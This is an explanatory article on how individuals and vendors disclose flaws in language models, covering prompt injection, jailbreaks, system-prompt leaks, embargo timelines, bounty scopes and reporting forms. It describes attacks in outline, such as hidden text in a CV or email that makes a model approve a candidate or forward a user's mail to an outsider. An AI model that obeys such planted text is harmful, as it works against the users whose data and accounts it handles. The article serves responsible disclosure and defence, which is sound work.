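# Reporting vulnerabilities in language models: how individuals and vendors handle disclosure, and the legal risks of testing live services

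## What is a vulnerability in a language model, and what is disclosure?

A language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic offer these models to the public as chatbots and as agents that can also read a user's email, browse the web and carry out tasks. A vulnerability in such a product is a weakness that lets somebody make it break its maker's rules or work against the person using it. Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about the weakness, usually first the company that can repair it and then the public.

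Anyone with an account can come across a weakness of this kind, and many who do are hobbyists. An individual finder is a person who discovers a flaw without being employed or contracted to test the product. The vendor is the company that makes or runs the flawed model or product. A product owner is a company that builds its product on another company's model, so a flaw may be the responsibility of the product owner, the model vendor, or both.

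The word "vulnerability" has no settled meaning. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI problems. Its broadest term is "flaw", which covers any conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a policy, written or implied, on safety, security or other unwanted effects. It defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference is that safety engineers say "hazard" and security professionals say "vulnerability". This split in vocabulary probably causes some of the disagreement about which AI flaws deserve a security team's attention.

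### How a chatbot takes in text

A user's message to a hosted chatbot is only part of what the model receives. The operator, the company that runs the service, has already written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that is usually hidden from the user and might tell the model to discuss only train tickets. The service combines the system prompt with the user's message and any outside content the task needs, such as a web page or an email. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token.

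In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2022) used a toy translation service to explain what can go wrong. The service sent GPT-3, OpenAI's main model at the time, a single fixed line asking for a translation, followed by whatever the user typed. GPT-3 translated an ordinary sentence into Spanish. But the day before Willison's post, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which the text to be translated contained an instruction to print a silly phrase, and GPT-3 printed the phrase.

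Willison coined the term prompt injection for text that makes a model follow someone's instructions when they conflict with those of its operator or user. The injection is indirect when the text sits in content that the model reads, so the attacker never needs access to the product. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate.

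The title refers to an older flaw, SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases, and careless websites used to paste visitors' text straight into SQL commands, so a visitor could type a command into a name field and the database would run it. Programmers can now fix this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note to his post calling it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current designs. David C explains that a database treats instructions and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token. Vendors can make attacks harder by marking passages as data and training models to give instructions priority, but the model only learns this boundary, and nothing in its design enforces it. David C thinks prompt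 injection may never be fully fixed, and he advises developers to limit the damage instead. For instance, a model should have no access to powerful tools while it is reading email from strangers.

Someone who reports an SQL injection can expect a repair, but someone who reports a prompt injection may see the vendor block the exact wording or restrict what the model is allowed to do, leaving the underlying weakness in place. The same input can also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) points out that AI vulnerabilities often exploit probabilistic systems, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair.

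### Four kinds of finding

Vendors tend to sort reports by who gets hurt, and much less by how clever the input was.

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its vendor's rules forbid. A universal jailbreak works across most forbidden subjects, and sometimes on several vendors' models. The mildest jailbreaks get a chatbot to use rude language, which OpenAI (2026) gives as an example of a jailbreak outside its public Safety Bug Bounty. Microsoft treats forbidden output as a content issue, which it judges in or out of scope but does not rate for severity, and Google (2023) excluded jailbreaks that affect only the user's own session. Some content issues are serious. Microsoft's list includes material on chemical and biological weapons that the public cannot readily find, and OpenAI runs private campaigns on biological risk.

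The system prompt can also leak. In February 2023, one day after Microsoft unveiled its Bing chatbot, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu got it to reveal its opening instructions, as *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* reported. Willison had predicted the previous autumn that companies would see their prompts as valuable property. Vendors have since treated leaks as less serious, at least as a security matter. Microsoft now states that extracting a system prompt is "not considered to be a vulnerability", and Google's 2023 criteria counted a leak only if the prompt held sensitive information.

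Indirect prompt injection can qualify as a vulnerability when it reaches another person's data or triggers an action. OODA Loop describes a harmless demonstration in which a doctored Google Calendar event could open smart shutters and turn off the lights. Microsoft classifies injections that let an attacker take another user's data or perform privileged actions in that user's name. It rates them Critical if the victim need not do anything and Important if the victim must click. OpenAI also accepts such attacks if they work at least half the time, but files them under its safety programme rather than its security one. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections were out of scope. However, Google's programme pays for attacks that alter a victim's account or leak sensitive data without the user's approval, whatever the technique,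 and a serious indirect injection does this.

Finally, the software around a chatbot can have ordinary bugs. For example, a chat website might show one customer's saved conversations to another because the server doesn't check who is requesting them, a flaw that doesn't involve the model. Security teams have handled such mistakes for decades. Google lists authentication and authorisation flaws among the standard examples for its general reward programme, OpenAI sends reports of access beyond a user's permissions to its Security Bug Bounty, and Microsoft applies its existing definitions.

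A real finding can fall into more than one of these categories. The security firm PromptArmor reported that a page where developers read their OpenAI logs displayed model output unsafely, so an injection planted in an outside source could steal data when a developer opened the log. OpenAI, which eventually confirmed the flaw, can fix the page even if nobody can stop the model from obeying planted text. Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. This confusion matters to finders because the label on a report can determine which team reads it, or whether any team does.

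### Publish at once, or report in private?

The customs that now apply to AI flaws developed around conventional software. In November 1988, after a self-spreading program called the Morris worm hit the early internet, the Pentagon's research agency had the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) set up at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC passes reports between finders and vendors and publishes notes on them. Five years later, Scott Chasin founded the Bugtraq mailing list, partly because he was dissatisfied with CERT/CC. Its subscribers published flaws whether or not the vendor had responded, a practice that became known as full disclosure.

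Supporters and opponents of full disclosure argued through the 1990s. According to Synack's *From subversives to CEOs*, supporters said that publication let system administrators defend themselves against methods the underground already knew. Opponents said that it armed attackers, and that using it to pressure vendors amounted to extortion. The argument continued in 2001, when Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy", according to *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001) by the security writer Bruce Schneier. Schneier defended the practice. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), he argued that secrecy helps only if attackers cannot find the flaw for themselves and vendors will spend money on repairing flaws that nobody knows about, and he doubted both conditions.

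Most of the industry settled on coordinated disclosure as a compromise. The finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the work as gathering information from finders and coordinating how the affected parties share it. The embargo is the limited period in which the finder keeps quiet to give the vendor time to respond.

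CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the disclosure period at 45 days from the first report, whether or not a patch is available, though exceptions can make it shorter or longer. CERT/CC considers this already tough for a large organisation. It rejects waiting indefinitely for a fix because, in its experience, finders who see no responsible way to publish often feel forced to go public to make the vendor act. It forwards each report to the vendor, withholds the reporter's name on request, and may decline a case.

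Dave Kuszmar, an individual finder, reported a jailbreak in ChatGPT, and CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) appeared 45 days later, on 30 January. It credited Kuszmar and reported that OpenAI had mitigated the problem. CERT/CC called the jailbreak a vulnerability, so a coordinator and a vendor's bounty team can evidently use different names for the same sort of finding.

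The better-known custom is 90 days, which Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has long followed, but that period is now shrinking. In November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero will publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The old policy had added up to 30 days for users to install a patch. Project Zero dropped that allowance because attackers with AI tools can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the embargo on flaws that Anthropic reports to others to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Anthropic reasons that if one model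 can find a bug, other models will increasingly find it too, so the bug can no longer be expected to stay secret for three months.

Silvanovich reports that vendors objected to a sudden cut in the deadline. It could expose users while companies were still speeding up their repairs, and it could lead companies to fix Project Zero's bugs before more serious ones. Some vendors might also stop trying to meet the deadline. Project Zero is therefore shortening the period in stages.

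All these timetables assume that the vendor can finish the repair, and usually that someone can check it. Silvanovich concedes that deciding whether a bug is fixed has always been hard, particularly in code the vendor keeps on its own machines, and Project Zero will no longer make its deadline depend on that judgment. A hosted language model is an extreme case of such code. An outsider can try the old input again, but if it fails, the vendor may have repaired the flaw or only filtered those particular words, or the input may have failed by chance.

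Two international standards describe the vendor's half of the process, though neither gives an individual finder a right to an answer. ISO/IEC 29147 (2018) covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes information about its flaws, and ISO addresses it to vendors who choose to practise disclosure. Its companion, ISO/IEC 30111 (2019), covers how the vendor investigates the report and repairs the product between those two steps.

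### Paying for reports

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reports of flaws within its scope, which is the list of systems, flaws and testing methods it covers. A company that invites reports but pays nothing runs a vulnerability disclosure programme. In an early bug bounty, in 1983, the software firm Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its operating system. Netscape started a bounty for its browser in 1995, and Google opened its general programme in 2010. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd then began running bounties for other companies, which made it possible to earn a living from bounties.

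Google extended its rewards to AI products in 2023. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate AI programme in October 2025. By then Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related flaws, according to SecurityWeek. Most bounty programmes have excluded ordinary jailbreaks.

### The first report of prompt injection

Preamble, an AI security firm in Pittsburgh, privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI before the attack had a name. In early May 2022 its staff found that a line of user text could override the instructions they had given GPT-3. In one test, the model was sorting sentences into true and false and marked a "banana sentence" false because the text included an instruction to do so. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) shows that the firm wrote to OpenAI on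 3 May and that OpenAI confirmed receipt within thirty minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and, according to an older copy of its record, suggested mitigations on 19 May.

Preamble called the flaw "command injection" and kept its methods private. It also wrote a white paper and filed for patents on ways to reduce the risk, as its chief executive, Jeremy McHugh, recounts in *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class That Reshaped the Industry* (2026). McHugh attributes the flaw partly to OpenAI training its models to follow instructions, in January 2022. Earlier models only continued text, so attackers had no instruction-following to exploit.

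Then other people found the flaw. Goodside posted his examples on 11 September, Willison named it on the 12th, and Preamble published its correspondence on the 22nd to establish "an accurate historical record". Preamble sells protection against prompt injection, so it has an obvious interest in having been first, but the dated emails support its claim. Four months of silence had achieved little, since no general fix arrived in that time or afterwards and the flaw was simple enough for an outsider to rediscover by typing prompts. The silence probably did little harm either, because the models of 2022 had no access to anyone's files or email.

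### Who the finders are

A finder's resources and commercial interests affect almost everything that happens after a discovery. Preamble was a company with a product to sell and patents to file, while Kuszmar and Liu, judging by their reports, had only user accounts and persistence.

Individual finders usually pay for their own testing and see only what any customer sees. Their motives include bounties, credit, a job in security and the enjoyment of solving a puzzle. Few have a lawyer, which matters because testing a live service can raise questions under laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main United States law against unauthorised access to computers. Research on conventional bugs found that when people didn't report them, the most common reasons were threatening language on a company's website, the lack of an obvious place to report, and silence after an earlier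 report. Little evidence suggests that AI vendors are more welcoming. Longpre and colleagues found that only three of the twelve reporting systems they studied allowed anonymity.

Academics have salaries or grants, and often a university's lawyers and ethics board to consult. They want to publish, so an open-ended embargo hurts them more than it hurts a hobbyist. Even with this support, they don't always know where to report a flaw. Several researchers asked Longpre and colleagues where to send flaws that affected more than one developer, and the answer was often several places, each with its own form.

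Security firms can pay for testing time and legal advice. A striking finding also brings them publicity, so they have reason both to do careful work and to make the result sound alarming.

Vendors have most of the power in disclosure. They can inspect the model and the logs, they decide what counts as fixed, and they write the terms under which outsiders may test. They have good reasons to be cautious, since a report can be wrong and a published method can hurt their users. But when Google and Anthropic report flaws in other people's software, they set the deadline themselves. If a hobbyist tries to hold a vendor to a 30-day deadline, the vendor can close their account.

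## How should an individual report a prompt injection or jailbreak?

Outsiders have no agreed procedure for reporting a flaw in an AI model. They have to put one together from the customs of software security and from proposals that researchers have published since 2025. These sources mostly share an outline in which the finder should prove the flaw by doing no more than necessary, record enough for someone else to check it, tell whoever can fix it, and settle a publication date. The sources differ on how long the finder should wait before publishing and which flaws warrant advance notice.

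### From discovery to publication

In a hypothetical case, a hobbyist uses an email assistant that a small company built on a large vendor's model. She discovers that hidden text in an incoming message sometimes makes the assistant forward another message from her inbox to an outside address. This is an indirect prompt injection, and it probably works against the company's other customers too.

The hobbyist first has to decide how much to prove. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes rules of engagement that AI researchers have borrowed from security testing, including doing no harm to users and safeguarding privacy. She can follow them by sending the doctored message to herself and letting the assistant forward a note she wrote for the test to another of her own addresses. Testing on someone else's inbox would prove nothing more and would expose that person's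 mail. If other people's data turns up anyway, she should stop, tell the company, and collect no more of it.

It is harder to say how little evidence is enough to report a jailbreak. The opening lines of a forbidden answer may show that the model did not refuse, but the vendor can reply that the rest would have been wrong or harmless. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies dispute the severity of findings even from FAR.AI, the nonprofit Gleave runs, which tests models for many of these companies before release. Someone who believes a jailbreak is universal also has to show that it works on several subjects. Screenshots with the dangerous passages blacked out are a reasonable compromise, and Barton-Cooper used redacted evidence in his own report.

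Sexual material involving children needs separate treatment because possessing or submitting it can be illegal, even as evidence and even if a model generated it. Longpre and colleagues found that few of the twelve reporting systems they surveyed gave any guidance on this. Child-safety organisations told them that detailed evidence should go only to specialist bodies, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, following those bodies' instructions. The developer should get at most a note that names the model and the type of risk.

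The hobbyist then writes down the conditions of her test. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that engineers need to know the model version, the country, and whether the finder used a website, a programming interface or another company's product, because the same model may be available through all three. Most forms ask only for the model's name. She should add the date and time, any settings she could see, the exact text, and the number of tries, including failures. If the product doesn't show a version number, the time of the test is the best substitute. A session identifier is especially useful because the company may be able to use it to find the exchange in its logs and confirm that the attack worked, even if its engineers can't repeat it.

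Someone reporting a prompt injection or jailbreak does not need to explain its cause. Academics consulted by Longpre and colleagues doubted that an outsider could tell whether training data, user feedback or the system prompt was responsible, especially in a closed product. A plain account of what the person expected the assistant to do and what it did instead is more reliable than a theory about the cause.

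The report should go to both the small company and the model vendor, because both have something to fix. The company can stop its assistant from forwarding mail without the user's consent, and the vendor can train the model to resist injected text or filter that text out. Each should be told that the other has the report. If the flaw were only in the company's own code, reporting it to the company would be enough.

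A finder should usually report a jailbreak to the model's vendor, but the vendor may have no suitable channel. As of August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for jailbreak reports. For jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, both required the finder to gain admission to a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic had also opened an unpaid programme for jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone could submit to it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and could report the same jailbreak to other vendors. Google pointed users to the feedback buttons in its products, which give no room to describe a method. A finder should read a channel's terms before submitting, because a broad agreement with one vendor may prevent them from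 sending the same report to another.

The first message should propose a publication date. CERT/CC's 45-day period is one precedent. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the nonprofit evaluator Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days after telling the developer before publishing. The hobbyist can offer more time if the company shows it is working on the problem, and can say that she will otherwise approach CERT/CC, which has published notes on jailbreaks. She should not mention money, because a demand for payment next to a publication date can look like extortion.

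A date also gives her something to act on if nobody answers. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the address that xAI (now SpaceXAI) gave for model issues, with evidence that included a redacted answer containing step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

When the date arrives, she can publish what the flaw allowed, which products it affected, when she reported it and what the companies did. She can leave out the text of the attack if people could still use it to do harm. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, sets a good example. It withholds hazardous details but states whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions, and it does not let developers redact a result because it is unfavourable.

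### What a success rate of 8% means

Suppose the hobbyist sent the doctored message 50 times and the assistant forwarded her note 4 times, a success rate of 8%. If an engineer at the company then tries it 10 times, and the tries are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.92^10, or about 43%, so even a careful engineer could miss a real flaw.

If an input succeeds with probability p on each try, the chance that it fails all n tries is (1 − p)^n. For an input that succeeds 8% of the time, this chance falls to 5% at 36 tries, so 36 tries give a 95% chance of at least one success.

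| True success rate | Chance that 10 tries all fail | Chance that 36 tries all fail | Tries needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | practically zero | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 0.03% | 14 |
| 8% | 43% | 5% | 36 |
| 2% | 82% | 48% | 149 |

The hobbyist's own figure is also uncertain, because four successes in 50 tries are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. If the true rate is 2%, the company would need 149 tries rather than 36. Her report should therefore give the raw count as well as the percentage, and say how many tries a fair check would take.

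The same arithmetic applies after a claimed repair. If she tries 36 more times and fails every time, something has probably changed, because an unrepaired flaw with an 8% success rate would produce that result only one time in twenty. But the repair may be partial. If it lowered the rate to 5%, she would still see 36 straight failures about 16% of the time. A common rule of thumb is that after n failures in a row, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is about 8% after 36 failures. Getting that limit down to 1% takes about 300 failures, and a hobbyist may hit a usage limit or trigger the vendor's monitoring long before then. The vendor can easily run 300 tries, so she should ask for its counts from before and after the repair.

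These calculations assume that every try is a new conversation with the same model under the same settings. Repeated attempts within one conversation can influence each other, and if the vendor has updated the model since the hobbyist's test, its engineers are testing a different model.

If an attacker sent the hidden text to a thousand customers of the email assistant, and each had the assistant read the message once, a success rate of 8% would mean about 80 successful attacks. This flaw would not qualify for OpenAI's safety bounty, which requires such injections to work at least half the time. The threshold lets staff sort reports quickly, because if a flaw works half the time, ten checks in a row would miss it only about once in a thousand times. However, it also excludes attacks that usually fail against any one person but reliably succeed against some members of a large group.

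### Where the customs of software security fit badly

A conventional bug is usually present in one version of a program and fixed in the next, so anyone with both versions can reproduce the bug and check the repair. Longpre and colleagues note that a model has no such distinct exploited and unexploited states, and that users of a hosted service often cannot see which version they are using.

Standard vulnerability reports reflect conventional software bugs. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes a record with fifteen fields for each AI vulnerability, including the model's version, the root cause, a severity score and a status such as "unresolved" or "patched". The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which is the usual one for software, focuses on lost secrecy, corrupted data and interrupted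 service, and can miss a flaw that only makes a model's decisions worse. Because a fixed score suits a changing model poorly, the paper suggests rescoring flaws as models change, but it leaves open how often to do this and how to contain the cost.

Their status field is also hard to fill in after a partial fix. If a vendor reduces the hobbyist's flaw from 8% to 1%, neither "unresolved" nor "patched" describes the result. It helps to ask the vendor what it changed, since blocking a phrase, retraining the model and removing the assistant's ability to forward mail are very different repairs. Transluce sometimes withholds some of its attack texts so that it can later verify a fix. A finder with several working variants could do the same, because a repair that stops only the reported variants has probably not fixed the underlying weakness. Withholding variants gives the vendor fewer examples to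 work from, so the finder should hold back only a few.

It is also hard to decide when an embargo should end if the flaw has no complete fix, and whether to publish such a flaw is a separate dispute. Silent updates complicate the timetable further, because a flaw can disappear before anyone reads the report and come back with a later model. The finder can deal with this only by recording, for every claim, what the assistant did, in which product, and on what date.

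### One report for several vendors

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Someone who reports it to only one vendor leaves the rest exposed, but reporting it to a dozen takes more work and gives more people the chance to leak the method. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which 34 researchers published in March 2025, is the most complete proposal for handling flaws that affect several vendors. Two of those researchers, Longpre and Appel, summarise its recommendations in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025).

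Finders would fill in a standard AI Flaw Report that identifies the system, gives the times, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, lists the policies the flaw violates, and includes tags to help the recipient set priorities. For a flaw in a model's output, the finder would also report how often relevant prompts produce the bad output, such as the "4 of 50" in the hobbyist's notes.

Longpre and Appel want developers to set up a proper reporting interface. They object that many companies offer only an email address, which does not let someone who reports a flaw stay anonymous and still take part as the developer reproduces and fixes it. They also want developers to accept reports of safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security flaws, and to promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the published rules.

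The most ambitious recommendation is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive each report and route it to the companies concerned. These might include the model's developer, the businesses that host it and the makers of apps that use it. For sensitive flaws, the centre would also set the period before public disclosure and handle requests to extend it. Finders would no longer have to work out whom to notify, which is difficult because an outsider often cannot know which products use a model.

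The 34 authors came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, the bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd, and the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. That range suggests people on both sides of a report see the problem, but the paper did not commit any of their employers to answering reports.

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of the scheme. Longpre and colleagues first compared existing forms, which ranged from 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on the research organisation MITRE's form for reporting attacks on AI systems. Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and learned that finders wanted short forms while recipients wanted detail.

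The resulting form has up to thirty fields, which appear as they become relevant, and only six are required. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether somebody with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether child sexual abuse material is involved. If the answer to the last is yes, the form stops the normal submission and directs the user to the proper authorities. The answers to the other two determine which questions follow. At the end, the user can download the report in a format that other organisations' software can read, and choose who should receive it. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy by default, which avoids creating a store of unrepaired flaws that would attract attackers.

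Several changes to the form during development show what worries finders. Contact details became optional, and the form gained an "unknown" option for people who could not identify the model. The heading "policy violations" became "potential policy violations" because the original wording seemed to make the finder admit to wrongdoing.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released the system described in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. They estimate that filing separately with a dozen organisations could take a day or more, so working delivery would save a hobbyist real effort. In the limited testing so far, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier, and the developers fixed the points where the researchers got stuck. This is good evidence that people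 can complete the form, but Longpre and colleagues leave for future work whether it leads to more reports or quicker repairs.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house that would grade jailbreaks against a common standard, notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and pay finders from a fund the companies contribute to. At present, the company that receives a jailbreak report also decides how serious the jailbreak is, and it has a reason to rate it as minor. Independent grading would address that conflict of interest, which better reporting forms cannot do.

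### Which flaws deserve advance notice?

Coordinated disclosure normally begins with private notice. Transluce follows that rule for only some of its findings. Version 1.0 of its policy, dated 27 August 2026, divides flaws into two groups.

In this policy, Transluce defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible flaw that is widely considered undesirable, that malicious users could exploit to cause concrete harm in the near term, and that has a specific, feasible technical fix. Transluce includes the small minority of safeguard weaknesses that are most severe, such as universal jailbreaks and those involving biological or offensive cyber capabilities. It generally tells the developer first. The 60-day limit applies to products already available to the public, and Transluce extends it only by agreement with a developer that is trying in good faith to fix the flaw. If the flaw may affect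 other systems, Transluce may also inform their developers.

Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice of behavioural flaws, such as flattery of the user, manipulation, hate speech and poor responses to people in mental distress. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help the public. For example, a public warning that a chatbot encourages users' delusions may help families choose a safer product without giving criminals anything useful.

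The distinction is sensible, but prompt injection doesn't fit it neatly. The hobbyist's flaw could clearly cause concrete harm, but it has no complete technical fix, so a strict reading would exclude it from the security group. It is probably best to consider the particular product. The small company can stop its assistant from forwarding mail, which is a specific and feasible fix even though the model remains vulnerable to injected instructions. Universal jailbreaks raise the same difficulty, which Transluce avoids by naming them explicitly.

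The policy allows Transluce to skip advance notice for developers that offer researchers no safe harbour or have a pattern of retaliating against them, which gives companies a small incentive to treat researchers well. Transluce may also withhold details that would mainly help attackers. It acknowledges that if it signs a non-disclosure agreement to get special access to a model, the agreement could prevent it from following its own policy. A hobbyist with an ordinary account and no such agreement is freer to disclose.

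Transluce wrote the policy to satisfy AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI models. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover during independent evaluations. The standard covers the conditions for independence, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises as sufficient access and resources, freedom of analysis and transparent methods. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists Transluce, the evaluator METR and the research institute RAND among the Forum's founding members, and records that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard.

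Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules have large gaps, and that it cannot stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence an evaluator. This could affect disclosure as well as test results, since an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient about a deadline. AEF-1 is written for organisations and places no duty on hobbyists, but they can still borrow the idea of writing down their disclosure rules before they find anything, which makes it harder for a vendor to portray a deadline as a personal threat.

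### The ChatGPT embargo of 2023

Researchers applied the 90-day custom to a chatbot as early as 2023. On 11 July, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, discovered that they could make ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data. They recovered more than ten thousand examples for about $200 in queries, including fragments of names, phone numbers and email addresses. They told OpenAI on 30 August and gave it 90 days, until 28 November, before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023).

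A hobbyist could report such a flaw with far fewer than ten thousand examples. But the researchers were making a claim about scale, and they also had to show that the output was memorised text, which they did by comparing it with nine terabytes of material from the web. They knew of no other production model that the ChatGPT attack worked on, so they had only one vendor to wait for.

OpenAI appears to have cooperated. *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025), a WIRED article reposted by the trade association OAIMA, says that the finders worked with the company to make sure it had fixed the flaw before they published. Nasr and colleagues are more guarded in their paper, writing that they "believe it is now safe to share this finding". Any such fix was narrower than the problem, since they concluded that the training methods then used to control a model's behaviour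 did not remove what it had memorised. Some of the finders later helped write the 2025 proposal for coordinated flaw reports, according to MIT Media Lab's excerpt from the same article.

Several other researchers independently discovered the underlying exploit in early August, several weeks before Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI and the embargo began. At least one posted about it on Twitter, apparently without realising that the text came from the training data. The embargo therefore mainly kept private the explanation of why the strange output mattered. This had some value, because an attacker who understood the explanation would have known to search for personal information. But the team had taken 50 days to tell OpenAI, and a quick preliminary warning in July might have protected users more than the last few weeks of the embargo did.

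Cases like this support the common objection that long embargoes protect vendors more than users. While the finder waits, customers keep trusting a product with a known weakness. Schneier's doubts about secrecy in ordinary software apply here too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to non-disclosure agreements with no end date, which they think do more for the reputation of AI companies than for public safety.

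A working jailbreak takes no skill to copy, so publishing one before the vendor can respond gives it to people who would never have found it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and favour a time-limited embargo, during which other affected companies and governments are told. The old argument for immediate publication, that it let system administrators defend themselves, is also weaker here because the user of a hosted chatbot can do little except switch off a feature or stop using the product. A warning without the jailbreak itself is enough for that.

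So the objection is convincing against long or indefinite silence but much weaker against a short embargo. For the hobbyist's email assistant, a 45-day embargo would be defensible. If the company has done nothing after a week or two, she could warn its customers that the assistant may forward their mail, without revealing the text that makes it do so.

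## What do vendors do with the reports they receive?

The hobbyist with the email assistant may find that its vendor has no channel for receiving reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), the first systematic study of how disclosure policies treat AI flaws, looked at 264 AI vendors and found no reporting channel at 36% of them. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

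### What vendors promise in writing

Piao and colleagues chose companies from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market-research firm. For each company, they searched security.txt files (the standard place for a website to list its security contact), the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, and ordinary web results, then checked the company's own website. They found no reporting channel of any kind at 96 companies and only a contact address at another 21. Of the whole sample, 40% ran a bug bounty and 16% accepted reports without paying for them.

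The researchers divided the 168 policies they found into standard elements, such as scope, rules for testing and promised response times. They then extracted 422 units of text about AI and sorted them by theme. To check the sorting, two of them independently coded the same 100 units. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They also used archived copies to trace 205 AI-related changes to the policies between 2018 and 2025.

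They ended up with three postures:

| Posture | Vendors | What the company offers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | Accepts some AI flaws, or names another place to send them | Google, Amazon, OpenAI |
| Silent | 115 | A reporting channel, with no mention of AI in its policy | Cursor, Zoom, Samsung |
| Restrictive | 103 | No channel (96 vendors), or an explicit refusal of AI reports (7) | Otter, Tripadvisor, Nubank |

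The proactive vendors fall into three groups. Nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explain which AI flaws they want reported and usually why they reject others. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, only add AI products or types of flaw to their existing lists. The remaining eight send reports of AI problems to a separate form or address and pay nothing for them. OpenAI was in this last group when the data ended in August 2025, but it has since opened its Safety Bug Bounty.

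"Restrictive" is a harsh word for most of the companies in that row. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors without a channel may be young firms that have not yet set up formal security processes. Only seven vendors refuse AI reports, and one of them, the Brazilian bank Nubank, called its exclusion temporary. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, because the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse add up to 53, but the study elsewhere counts 48 vendors that mention AI flaws.

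Vendors are much more willing to accept a flaw when they define it by its consequences. Unauthorised access to data was in scope in every policy that mentioned it, prompt injection in 10 of 14, jailbreaking in 3 of 11, and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) in only 1 of 7. These samples are small, so a few companies changing their policies could shift the proportions a lot. Still, the pattern suggests that a finder whose prompt injection exposes other people's mail should begin the report by describing that exposure.

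Product owners seem less prepared to receive reports than companies that make their own models. Of the companies that make their own models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% lacked a reporting channel, while 68% of data-science platform vendors had no channel. Because a flaw may lie in a model that the product owner doesn't control, Piao and colleagues recommend that product owners either forward reports to the model's vendor or state which AI services they depend on. Either practice would make it clear to hobbyists where to send a report.

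### Policies, incidents and research

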